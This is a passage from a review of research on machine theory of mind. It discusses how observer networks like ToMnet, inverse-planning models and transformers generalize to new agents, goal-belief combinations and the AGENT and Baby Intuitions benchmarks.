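In practice, an observer trains on a limited number of agents, which it could treat as the entire population or as a sample from a larger one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared these two strategies in a setting very similar to ToMnet's random agents. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were trained to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. The proportions of balls in each urn came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. A memorizing predictor identifies which urn from training the current one most resembles, while a generalizing predictor uses the counting formula, which works for any urn. The transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor if training had included few urns, and like the generalizing predictor if it had included many.

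In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can generalize to new regression tasks. Each task was a hidden set of eight weights. The transformer was given up to 16 examples of inputs and the noisy outputs these weights produced, and had to predict the output for the next input. A new set of weights corresponds to a new agent, and the examples correspond to that agent's past behavior.

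The transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. When trained on 32 tasks, it did poorly even on tasks halfway between two of its training tasks. As the number of tasks increased, it gradually came to match ridge regression, the best method when the weights can take any value. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of the same tasks generally made the transformer memorize more below the threshold, but made it better at new tasks above it. Doubling the number of weights in each task roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The threshold for a smaller transformer was only between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

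Researchers disagree about how stable the general solution is. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even transformers trained on many urns slowly drifted back toward memorizing as training went on, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported. Their explanation is that the network learns the counting rule first because it takes less capacity to store than a list of urns, but the list fits the training data slightly better, so the network shifts toward it if training lasts long enough. This takes longer when there are more urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above some level of diversity, a network never memorizes. The switch from memorizing to generalizing does not seem to depend on the training tasks being evenly spread, since *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found it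 with more structured collections of tasks.

Generalization depends on how varied the training tasks are as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed pole. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks within that range. With many tasks from a narrow range, they succeeded on new tasks within it but failed outside it. Once the range extended to about 120° from the pole, they did equally well in every direction, including those left out of training. An ideal Bayesian observer could not do this, because it would always choose the nearest task within the range.

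In ten dimensions, however, 94% of directions lie within 120° of the pole, so few directions were left for these transformers to extrapolate to. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, the figure is 75%. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to everything they had trained on.

These thresholds come from regression problems and don't translate into a required number of agents, but they raise the question of whether ToMnet learned a list of its random training agents or the distribution they were drawn from. ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents of each type, with about 640 examples per agent. Predictions based on a stored list of 1,000 random agents would usually be close to the formula, so we can't tell from ToMnet's agreement with the formula which of the two it learned.

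In the experiment with neural-network agents, ToMnet saw about 270,000 examples of each of its 120 training agents. The regression results suggest that so much training on so few agents should encourage memorizing. ToMnet may have memorized the training agents and still predicted the new ones well because the two groups were so similar. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not report how accuracy changed with the number of training agents, which would have helped settle this. The regression results also suggest adding more agents, and more varied ones, to an observer's training data before adding more recordings of the same agents.

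But diversity alone would not give the observer a theory of mind. In the urn experiments, counting balls is the solution that works for every new urn.

### An observer that works from stored experience

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, built an observer that has no neural network at all. It relies on instance-based learning, a psychological theory of how people make decisions by recalling similar situations. Each memory, or instance, consists of a location in the maze, an action taken there and the outcome x that followed. Recent and frequent instances are easier to retrieve. The value of an action is the average of its remembered outcomes, weighted by the probability pᵢ of retrieving each one:

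V = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ.

The observer watched an agent for 500 episodes in one maze, inferred the agent's preferred object from what it had consumed, and then predicted its behavior in a new maze. It predicted the right object in 60% of cases when the preferred object was about as close as the nearest alternative or closer, and in 35% when it was much farther away. Chance was 25%. Nguyen and Gonzalez gave a similar task to 198 people, who watched only 20 episodes but whose accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's. The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, other people's viewpoints and thoughts about thoughts, but their scores did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the agents. This is weak evidence because they made predictions in only six mazes, but it fits the idea that people can do this task without much reasoning about minds.

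In a second experiment, the observer took a version of ToMnet's Sally-Anne test, in which a blue object might be swapped while the agent visited a subgoal. During training, the observer saw how far away the swap happened and how often the agent returned to the blue object's old location. Agents rarely returned if the swap was within two cells, where they could see it, and usually did if it was farther away. The observer learned this relationship and made roughly correct predictions for two kinds of agent that learned from experience. Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that the observer can predict false beliefs.

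A table of return frequencies by distance would be enough to make these predictions. The observer represents the agent's goal in a minimal sense, since it infers which object the agent prefers, but it has no variable for where the agent believes that object is. It uses a behavior rule, a regularity linking observable circumstances to actions. Its mistakes are consistent with this. Random agents seldom returned to the old location even when the swap was out of sight, and the observer treated them as if they had seen it. Frequent returns indicate an outdated belief only in agents trying to reach the object.

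Nguyen and Gonzalez's result therefore makes passing a Sally-Anne test in a maze weaker evidence that the observer represents beliefs when it has seen swaps in training. The result does not explain how ToMnet passed without seeing swaps in training, because an observer that counts returns would have had none to count.

### When agents differ in their goals

Defenders of ToMnet can reply that the random agents prove little. Those agents differ only in their action probabilities, so a good summary of their behavior is a summary of those probabilities. A summary that predicts goal-seeking agents well, they can argue, has to record what those agents want, because that is how they differ. ToMnet's embeddings support this, since they grouped goal-seeking agents by favorite object.

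Counting actions would also fail with goal-seeking agents, because an agent that wants the blue object may go left in one maze and up in the next. To use the embedding, ToMnet has to combine it with the layout of the new maze. A single stored preference then leads to different predictions in different mazes, which is much of what we expect from a representation of a goal. On this view, statistical inference about agents that differ in their goals is inference about goals, so "does statistics" and "represents goals" are not competing descriptions of ToMnet.

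Another result supports this reply. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view and penalized the amount of information in the embeddings. Some dimensions of the embeddings came to represent the field of view and others the favorite object. The four favorites formed the same pattern in these dimensions whether the agents saw far or not, so ToMnet had not stored a separate entry for each combination of preference and field of view.

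The reply is persuasive for goals in this limited sense, but attributing mental states also requires a variable for beliefs. The first goal-seeking agents could not be wrong about the maze, so representing their beliefs separately would not have improved an observer's predictions. Even for goals, the embedding only has to distinguish the agents. With four possible favorites, it could be a label for one of four familiar patterns of behavior. As long as all agents with the same label behave alike, predictions cannot show whether the label means "belongs to group three" or "wants the blue object".

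The distinctions the summary captures also depend on the population of agents. ToMnet's embeddings clearly separated agents with a three-by-three view from those that saw farther, but hardly distinguished seven-by-seven from nine-by-nine, two views that led to similar behavior. If every agent that wanted the blue object had a narrow view and every other agent had a wide one, an observer could predict them all without separating the preference for blue from the narrow view. The error would appear only when the observer was tested on a new combination, such as an agent that wanted the blue object and could see across the whole maze.

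## What does it take to predict a new combination of goal and belief?

Testing an observer on a combination of goal and belief left out of its training can show whether it separates the two. A world with two rooms and two fruits is enough to illustrate what the observer must do to pass.

An apple lies in room 1 and a pear in room 2. Each agent looks into both rooms before the fruits are swapped. Some agents see the swap, while others are outside and miss it. Each agent wants one of the fruits and goes to the room where it expects to find it. The observer can tell which fruit an agent wants from earlier episodes, in which the agent chose between an apple and a pear on the same table. It can also see where the agent was during the swap.

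| The agent wants | Saw the swap? | Goes to | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Room 2 | Yes |
| Apple | No | Room 1 | Yes |
| Pear | Yes | Room 1 | Yes |
| Pear | No | Room 2 | No |

The observer has seen agents that want the pear and agents that missed the swap, but never an agent of both kinds. Such an agent still expects the pear to be in room 2, so it goes there and finds the apple.

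### Why similarity points to the wrong room

An observer that interpolates will look for the training agents most similar to the new one. The pear-seeker that saw the swap and the apple-seeker that missed it each share a trait with the new agent, and both go to room 1. The only training agent that goes to room 2 shares neither trait with the new agent. The observer will therefore wrongly predict room 1.

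Adding the separate effects of goal and knowledge predicts the wrong room for an agent that wants the pear and missed the swap. An apple-seeker that saw the swap goes to room 2. It would go to room 1 if it wanted the pear instead, or if it had missed the swap. Each change shifts the prediction toward room 1, so adding both shifts it further in that direction. If agents have a 95% chance of going to the room where they believe their fruit is, or odds of 19 to 1, a logistic regression, which adds effects on the log odds, would give odds of 6,859 to 1 that the new agent goes to room 1. The true odds are 19 to 1 that it goes to room 2.

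The method fails because the effect of missing the swap depends on the agent's goal. Apple-seekers who miss it go to room 1, while pear-seekers who miss it go to room 2. A neural network can represent this interaction, but training on the three agents doesn't require it to. Their choices also fit the rule that an agent goes to room 2 only if it wants the apple and saw the swap, which wrongly predicts that the new agent will go to room 1.

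### Summing over goals and beliefs

An observer with separate variables for goals and beliefs can predict the agent's action a in situation s as follows:

P(a | s, past) = Σ P(a | g, b, s) P(g, b | past).

The sum runs over every pairing of a goal g with a belief b, where g is the fruit the agent wants and b is the layout it has in mind, either old or new. The last factor is the probability of the pairing given everything the observer has seen of the agent. The factor before it is the probability that an agent with this goal and belief would take action a.

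Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the agent wants the pear and, independently, 80% likely that it missed the swap. The probability that it wants the pear and believes the old layout is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The only other combination that leads to room 2, wanting the apple and knowing the new layout, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If agents go to the expected room 95% of the time, the probability of room 2 is 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.26, or about 0.72, so the observer correctly predicts room 2 even though it has never met an agent like this one.

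The formula gives this answer only under two conditions. One is that the observer treats goals and beliefs as independent before it has seen anything of the agent, even though they were not independent in its training data. No pear-seeker in training ever missed the swap, so an ideal Bayesian observer would rule out that pairing and divide the probability among the other three. If those three were equally common in training, the same evidence would lead it to give room 2 a probability of only 0.11.

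The other condition concerns P(a | g, b, s). Instead of a stored response for each pairing, the observer needs a procedure that takes the goal and the belief as inputs, such as finding fruit g in layout b and going there. This procedure covers all four agents and would work equally well with ten fruits and ten rooms. (The rule that agents go where they last saw the fruit they usually choose would also solve the example, without mentioning beliefs.)

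### Inverse planning, step by step

Inverse planning meets both conditions because researchers write the planner and the initial probabilities themselves. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with agents that could see their whole maze, so that only their goals were in question. In their model, each step costs the agent a little until it reaches its goal, and the planner computes the expected cost of every available move. It gives each move a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost. With a large β the agent nearly always takes the best route, and with a small β it often strays. Bayes' rule then turns the planner around:

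P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) P(goal | maze).

The model raises the probability of goals that would have made the observed route sensible. It then predicts the agent's next action using the sum above, but over goals alone.

In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move around or through a wall toward one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. A version of the model in which agents occasionally changed their goal correlated with these ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a simple heuristic, that the agent wants whatever it last moved toward, reached 0.96. The heuristic clearly failed only in a small set of scenes where the latest step suited two goals equally well. In these scenes, people also considered the earlier route. If the dot had gone around the wall despite a gap in it, they judged that it probably wasn't heading for the goal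 it could have reached more quickly through the gap.

The difference between the two was much clearer when people made predictions about a new situation. Another 23 people watched up to four of an agent's routes and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Some agents kept passing through the same spot on the way to their goal, even when this meant a detour. A model that allowed for such intermediate goals had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the heuristic.

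*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then added beliefs. In its scenes, a student leaves the office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve a campus with only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. People conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it isn't in the scene.

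The model reaches the same conclusion in four steps:

1. It works out what the student can see from each position.
2. It updates the student's beliefs. If the student initially gives each arrangement y of the trucks a probability b₀(y), then after an observation o from position x the new probability is b₁(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) b₀(y).
3. It plans for the student. Given a belief and a reward for eating at each truck, it computes how good each move is, taking into account the cost of walking and the chance of finding a better truck out of sight. As before, better moves are more probable.
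4. It repeats this for many pairings of initial beliefs and rewards. Bayes' rule then weights each pairing by how probable it makes the whole path.

A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have eaten at the truck behind the building. The pairing that explains both the walk and the return is a strong preference for Mexican food and some hope of finding it. When the student sees the Lebanese truck, they lose that hope (the second step) and go back to the Korean truck (the third).

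The model uses seven possible rewards for each truck, from −20 to 100, and a similar grid of initial beliefs. It combines every set of rewards with every belief, so its hypotheses already include every pairing of the two.

### How well the model matches people

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. The model's estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, analyzed more of the scenes and compared the model with three alternatives:

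| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two papers describe the same 78 original scenes and the same make-up of participants, so they probably analyze the same ratings, which would mean the later figures are not an independent replication.

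The model that used only motion cues had no variables for mental states and converted the student's movements toward or away from each spot directly into ratings, using ten weights that the researchers fitted to people's answers. It matched people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone would not be evidence for inverse planning over motion cues. The evidence for joint inference is that one model, with the same few assumptions, accounts for people's ratings of both desires and beliefs. In the 2011 analysis, a version that represented beliefs but never updated them did worse on both, with correlations of 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

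In a further experiment, 176 people had to infer where three food carts stood from an agent's path. They could not see the carts, but they knew that the agent liked cart A better than B and B better than C, and that A and B might be closed. If the agent looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot, and then returns north to eat, the north cart must be B, because the agent would have stayed at an open A and would not have settled for C without looking east. The west cart must be A, and it must be closed. The full model correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion cues, even though the researchers had fitted 48 new weights for the cues. The model used the same principles as before to answer a question it had not been developed for.

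*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) presents another inverse planner that reproduces the food-truck inferences. When the student has passed the Korean truck but not yet seen the far spot, the planner infers that the student probably doesn't know what is there and may well like Korean food least.

These studies measure how well the models agree with people, not how accurate either is. The experimenters drew the student's paths to cover a range of cases, so there were no real beliefs to check the judgments against. The models also did not learn from examples, so the studies cannot show whether a trained network could handle a pairing of belief and desire that was absent from its training. However, the studies show that a model with separate variables for beliefs and desires can account for many human judgments about unfamiliar scenes. Baker and colleagues' program considers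 every pairing at once, but they add that people need not do so. A person might settle on the student's desires first and then infer the beliefs.

### Thoughts made of parts

The demand that an observer handle new combinations comes from the generality constraint, a condition on having thoughts at all that the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Someone who can think that John is happy, and who has an idea of what it is to be sad, must be able to think that John is sad. If they can also think about Harry, they must be able to think that Harry is happy. Applied to the two rooms, the constraint means that an observer that can represent an agent as wanting the apple and having missed the swap must also be able to represent it as wanting the pear and having missed the swap. If it can't, it never represented the desire for the apple as a separate part.

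Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related argument in 1988 about what they called systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". If we learned a language by memorizing phrases, as tourists do from a phrase book, we could understand one of these sentences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that we understand both because the two sentences consist of the same parts, and so do the corresponding thoughts.

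They also described a kind of representation that would lack this property. A network might have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another, unrelated feature for "John as the one who is loved". Having the first feature would not help the network represent the second. Likewise, an observer with a single feature for "wants the apple and missed the swap" would have no separate feature for the missed swap that it could reuse for an agent that wants a pear.

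This argument supports the strong reading of the criterion, under which success with new combinations is evidence that an observer represents goals and beliefs separately. But it is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that there seemed to be no other explanation, and a simple rule that correctly predicted behavior for the same combinations would be an alternative.

Critics reply that human thought does not recombine freely either. Evans conceded that our thinking may only approximately meet the constraint, which he called an ideal. He also restricted it to predicates that suit their subject, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (Johnson, 2004) denies that even language is systematic in the usual sense. "Put" and "stow" are both verbs for placing things, but one can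 say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, "The basket is full" is complete without an "of" phrase, but "John is fond" is not. Johnson argues that the claim that thought is systematic has similar problems. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) defends that claim against its critics.

How much this matters for observers depends on how strictly one reads the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that it doesn't specify what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, or how many of the related thoughts a person must be able to have. Strict answers to all three questions make the constraint implausible even for people, and lenient answers make it trivial.

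To pass a test on a left-out pairing of goal and belief, an observer must use the combination to make a correct prediction, not merely be able to represent it. That requirement is strict, but it would be unreasonable to also require success on every combination. An observer that fails on one unusual pairing may still represent goals and beliefs separately, just as a person who misjudges one unusual character still has a theory of mind. A success rate over many left-out pairings, compared with people's success rate on the same ones, would therefore be more informative than a single pass or failure.

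### From first-order to higher-order beliefs

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested a different kind of recombination. "Where does Oliver think the ball is?" is a first-order question. "Where does Oliver think Jack thinks the ball is?" is a second-order question, and a third-order question adds another person. Children generally learn to answer first-order questions between the ages of four and six and second-order questions about a year or two later. Wang and Wang trained a transformer from scratch on Sally-Anne stories with only first-order questions, then tested it on second- and third-order questions about stories of the same kind. The test questions nested beliefs more deeply than the training questions did, using vocabulary the model had already seen.

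The researchers built 12 groups of stories, which differed in the number of characters, containers and links between characters. A link means that one character was still in the room when another left and so knows what the other believes. Each group had its own network, which saw over a million training examples and learned to answer nearly all first-order questions correctly. These are the results for stories with three containers, in percent:

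| Characters, links | Chance | First-named character's own belief | Network, second-order | Network, third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 33 | 78 | 79 | 69 |
| 5, 7 | 33 | 77 | 70 | 64 |
| 5, 8 | 33 | 73 | 62 | 50 |
| 6, 7 | 33 | 84 | 66 | 64 |
| 6, 8 | 33 | 82 | 62 | 57 |
| 6, 9 | 33 | 80 | 56 | 46 |

With four containers, where chance is 25%, the networks correctly answered 56% to 77% of second-order questions and 38% to 67% of third-order questions. Wang and Wang conclude from these scores that networks can generalize spontaneously from first-order to higher-order beliefs.

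But chance is too weak a baseline here, because the correct answer is always some named character's own belief. If Oliver saw Jack leave, the answer to the second-order question is what Jack believes. Otherwise, by a convention of the task, it is what Oliver believes. The middle column of the table gives the expected score of a network that always answers with Oliver's own belief. With four characters and four links, for example, Oliver has a link to Jack in a third of cases, and in a third of those the two believe the same thing. This shortcut is therefore right in 2/3 + 1/9, or 78%, of cases. The trained networks beat it in only two of the 12 groups, by one or two percentage points.

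Since most of the scores are lower than the shortcut's, the networks can't have been using it consistently. But the scores don't show that the networks nested one belief inside another. Picking Oliver or Jack at random and giving that character's own belief would be right 67% of the time with three containers, and four of the six networks scored lower. Larger networks did better. With about a billion parameters, their accuracy on both second- and third-order questions leveled off above 80%, which is higher than the shortcut's second-order score in stories with four or five characters. Accuracy on questions where Jack's belief is the right answer and differs from Oliver's would be more informative.

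Even a perfect score would not show whether the networks could solve the two-room problem. They had to apply "thinks" to a belief instead of a fact, but none of the questions was about what anyone wanted, so the networks never had to combine a goal with a belief.

### Choosing what to leave out

For a held-out split to be sound, the observer must have seen both the goal and the belief in training, each in other combinations. Otherwise, a failure could mean that it had never learned one of them. This is why Wang and Wang drew all their stories from a fixed vocabulary and kept the number of characters, links and containers the same in training and test. Doering and colleagues held out whole patterns of belief, which may make the belief itself new. Training must also include enough of the combinations. If it contained only apple-seekers that saw the swap and pear-seekers that missed it, both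 goals and both beliefs would be familiar, but every agent would go to room 2 and the observer could not learn what either trait does.

The observer must not have seen the tested combination of goal and belief before, even in the test agent's own past. If an earlier episode shows this agent missing a swap and going to the pear's old place, the observer can copy what happened. The agent's earlier episodes should reveal only its goal, for example by showing it choose between two fruits on a table. Ordinary episodes in the same two rooms can also let the observer predict correctly without considering the agent's belief. When no swap takes place, an agent seeking the pear goes to room 2, and an observer that ignores swaps the test agent missed will predict that it does the same.

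The test cases must also be ones where predicting from similarity to the training agents gives the wrong answer. Before testing the observer, researchers can work out what the nearest training agents, an additive model and the best available shortcut would predict, and count only the cases in which all of these predictions are wrong. In the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, the heuristic looked almost as good as inverse planning until researchers examined the scenes where the two disagreed. In Wang and Wang's stories, by contrast, a shortcut gives the right answer to most second-order questions.

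The two-room example meets this requirement whichever pairing researchers leave out, because every agent's two nearest neighbors go to the other room. Researchers could train four observers, leaving out a different pairing each time. The correct answer would be room 1 for two observers and room 2 for the other two, so observers that always chose the same room would score only 50%. Interpolation and the additive model would get all four wrong.

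## What happened when observers were tested outside their training population?

Two benchmarks from 2021, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, test observers on situations that never occurred in training. Unlike in the two-room example, the agents can see everything around them, so they are never mistaken. The tests concern preferences and efficient movement instead of beliefs. Between training and test, the benchmarks mainly change the situation, such as the obstacles in the agent's way or the number of objects it can choose from. Networks modeled on ToMnet still lost much of their accuracy.

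### Preference and effort in AGENT

AGENT contains 8,400 short 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves toward colored objects past walls, ramps, platforms and chasms. Shu and colleagues based its four scenarios on experiments with infants:

- **Goal preferences.** An agent chooses one of two objects. It should choose the same one again, even if the objects have changed places.
- **Action efficiency.** An agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object. If the obstacle then disappears, shrinks or gains a door, the agent should take the easier path.
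- **Unobserved constraints.** An agent jumps or swerves behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that made the detour worthwhile.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** An agent overcomes a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy obstacle for another. When it can have either, it should choose the first.

In each trial, the observer watches one or more videos of an agent and then rates how surprising a further video of the same agent is. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the observer rates the surprising video above the expected one, so guessing would score 0.5. Shu and colleagues also had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials. Every pair was in the right order when ten people's ratings were averaged, and a single person's accuracy was 0.91.

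They compared two observers. ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet that predicts the agent's path from a list of everything in the scene, with each item's class, position, size and color. Its surprise is the gap between the predicted and the actual path. BIPaCK is an inverse planner with a physics engine. It assumes that an agent takes the path with the highest value, where

value = reward of the object reached − total effort along the path.

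BIPaCK infers the rewards and costs of effort that best explain the agent's earlier paths. A path's probability is proportional to exp(−0.2 × distance), so it falls as the path gets farther from the planner's own.

| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| The same scenario without the tested type | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| The other three scenarios | 0.71 | 0.94 |

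With all types in training, ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a single person, but this average hides a weakness. In two of the scenarios, the agent has to choose between two objects in the test video. Sometimes both are equally easy to reach. In other trials, including types 1.2 and 1.4, a harder obstacle stands in front of the object the agent likes less. The agent then always goes to the object that is easier to reach, so an observer can predict its choice without knowing anything about its preferences. Shu and colleagues concluded that ToMnet-G used this shortcut, and its scores on the individual trial types support them:

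| Trial type | Effort at test | ToMnet-G, all types in training | ToMnet-G, scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 1.1 | Equal | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Preferences, 1.3 | Equal | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Trade-offs, 4.1 | Equal | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Preferences, 1.2 | Favors the preferred object | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Preferences, 1.4 | Favors the preferred object | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Trade-offs, 4.2 | Favors the preferred object | 0.97 | 0.95 |

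When the scenario was missing from training, the network averaged 0.93 on trials where the agent's effort revealed the answer and 0.52 on trials where it had to know the agent's preference. On the simplest preference trials, it scored only 0.57 even after training on trials of the same type, so the unfamiliar scenario doesn't fully explain its difficulty with preferences.

ToMnet-G's lowest score was 0.05, on a type of efficiency trial (2.5) in which the surprising video shows the agent passing through a wall. Guessing would have scored about 0.5, so the network's predictions were systematically wrong. In the other four types of efficiency trial, the obstacle has gone, moved aside, shrunk or gained an opening, so the expected path is always fairly direct. A network trained only on these could learn to predict direct paths, and would then rate a path through a wall as less surprising than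 a detour around it. After training on type 2.5 as well, ToMnet-G ordered every pair correctly.

BIPaCK had the most trouble with small walls. It sometimes predicted that an agent would walk around a wall when the agent actually jumped over it, because its estimate of the effort needed to jump was wrong. Without the earlier videos of the agent, its accuracy would have fallen by a further 10 to 15 percentage points, so it was using information about that individual.

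### The pull of the nearer object

In the preference test of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the one based on Woodward's experiment, two objects switch places after an agent has chosen the same one eight times. Networks train on 28,000 episodes of four simpler tasks, each of which omits something that the tests require:

| In training | Only at test |
|---|---|
| An agent walks past barriers to a single object | A choice between two objects at a distance |
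| An agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it | A walk to the preferred object |
| One agent replaces another, with only one object in the scene | A newcomer with a choice of objects |
| An agent behind a barrier frees itself with a key | A barrier around the object |

To pass the preference test, an observer must combine what it learned about preferences with what it learned about walking. This is a form of recombination, but it combines two kinds of episode rather than a goal and a belief.

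Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks that, like ToMnet, summarize an agent's earlier behavior in a character embedding. Video-RNN predicts the next video frame, while BC-RNN and BC-MLP predict the agent's next action. As in AGENT, the score is the percentage of pairs in which the network rates the unexpected outcome as more surprising, and chance is 50%. On the preference test, Video-RNN scored 47.6% and BC-RNN scored 48.3%. In about 70% of trials, these two networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of its earlier choices.

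BC-MLP scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned that the agent preferred a place, even though its training data included agents that followed an object from place to place.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest another reason for the failure of Video-RNN and BC-RNN. In the training task that taught preferences, the objects were right beside the agent, so the recordings were short. Both networks learned to predict preferences in that task, but they read recordings step by step. They may have failed the test because they couldn't summarize its longer recordings, rather than because they represented preferences incorrectly. This explanation doesn't fit BC-MLP, which averages over a sample of steps in no particular order.

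In another test, an agent chooses the same object eight times, and then either this agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. The observer should be more surprised when the original agent does this, because the observer has no information about the newcomer. All three networks scored between 48% and 51%. This adds little to the first result, since a network that ignores an agent's preference cannot link that preference to the agent.

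The networks also overestimated how efficiently agents would act. They scored 93% or more at predicting that an agent would take the shortest path. But after watching an agent make eight pointless detours, they should have been less surprised by another. On this test, Video-RNN scored 50.1%, BC-RNN 56.5% and BC-MLP 73.8%.

### A solution with preferences built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes an inverse planner with two further variables for each agent. The first, θ, gives the probability that the agent will choose each object as its goal. The second, β, comes from Baker and colleagues' planner and measures how efficiently the agent moves. Both stay the same across recordings, so the model can accumulate evidence about each agent.

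The prior for θ is a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, so the counting rule for random agents also applies here, but to goals instead of movements. After an agent has chosen the same one of two objects eight times out of eight, the probability that it will choose that object again is (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 0.9. For a new agent, the probability is 1/2. The model therefore predicts which object the familiar agent will choose but not which one the new agent will, because its designers gave each agent a separate θ. Similarly, repeated detours lower the model's estimate of β, which makes further detours less surprising.

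The model scored 99.7% on the preference test, 99.2% on the test with a newcomer and 96.6% on the test with an inefficient agent. A model with variables for preference and efficiency can therefore pass. But this model did not learn those variables, so its scores are not evidence that a network could learn them from the 28,000 training episodes.

### Later networks, and infants on the same tests

Networks have since done better. In 2022, Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, reported that a video transformer matched infants' expectations more closely than the earlier networks, although it still made characteristic errors. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built a network called IRENE, which receives each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations.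 The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Observer | Prefers an object, not a place | Preference belongs to one agent | Inefficient agent stays inefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 26.3 | 48.7 | 73.8 |
| BC-RNN | 48.3 | 48.2 | 56.5 |
| Video-RNN | 47.6 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| Video transformer | 80.8 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| IRENE | 48.5 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Bayesian model | 99.7 | 99.2 | 96.6 |

The video transformer learned from the training episodes to predict choices by object, without a built-in planner. But none of these networks both recognized preferences and tied them to the right agent. IRENE's scores are puzzling, because an observer can hardly tie a preference to an agent without noticing the preference. The recordings may explain the scores. In the first test, the preferred object stays in roughly the same place throughout the eight recordings, while in the second it moves around. An observer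 that confuses objects with places would have trouble only with the first test.

IRENE performed best when trained on all four tasks, which Bortoletto and colleagues take as evidence that it combines knowledge from different tasks. But they found that training on one kind of task did not necessarily help with similar tests, and that training on unrelated tasks sometimes did. If the network were simply combining the relevant skills, one would expect training on similar tasks to help most.

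Infants did not pass every test either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked. In two experiments, the infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for the other one, and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. But their looking times did not differ reliably between a familiar agent and a newcomer choosing a new object (p = 0.071, with slightly longer looks at the newcomer). They also looked for about as long whether or not the usual object was out of reach when the agent went to the other one (p = 0.89).

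Infants may have these expectations even if their looking times don't differ. In an earlier study with human actors, infants of 9 and 13 months did treat preferences as specific to a person. But because 11-month-olds showed no difference in looking times on these videos, a network can fail the newcomer test and still match them.

An observer might also reasonably expect a new agent to share earlier agents' preferences. If most agents in a population like the same things, one agent's choice is evidence about the next agent's. The Bayesian model treats agents' preferences as independent because its designers assumed that they are. None of the training tasks shows two agents choosing between the same two objects, so a network would have no direct evidence about whether agents share preferences.

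### Where generalization fails when an opponent is mistaken

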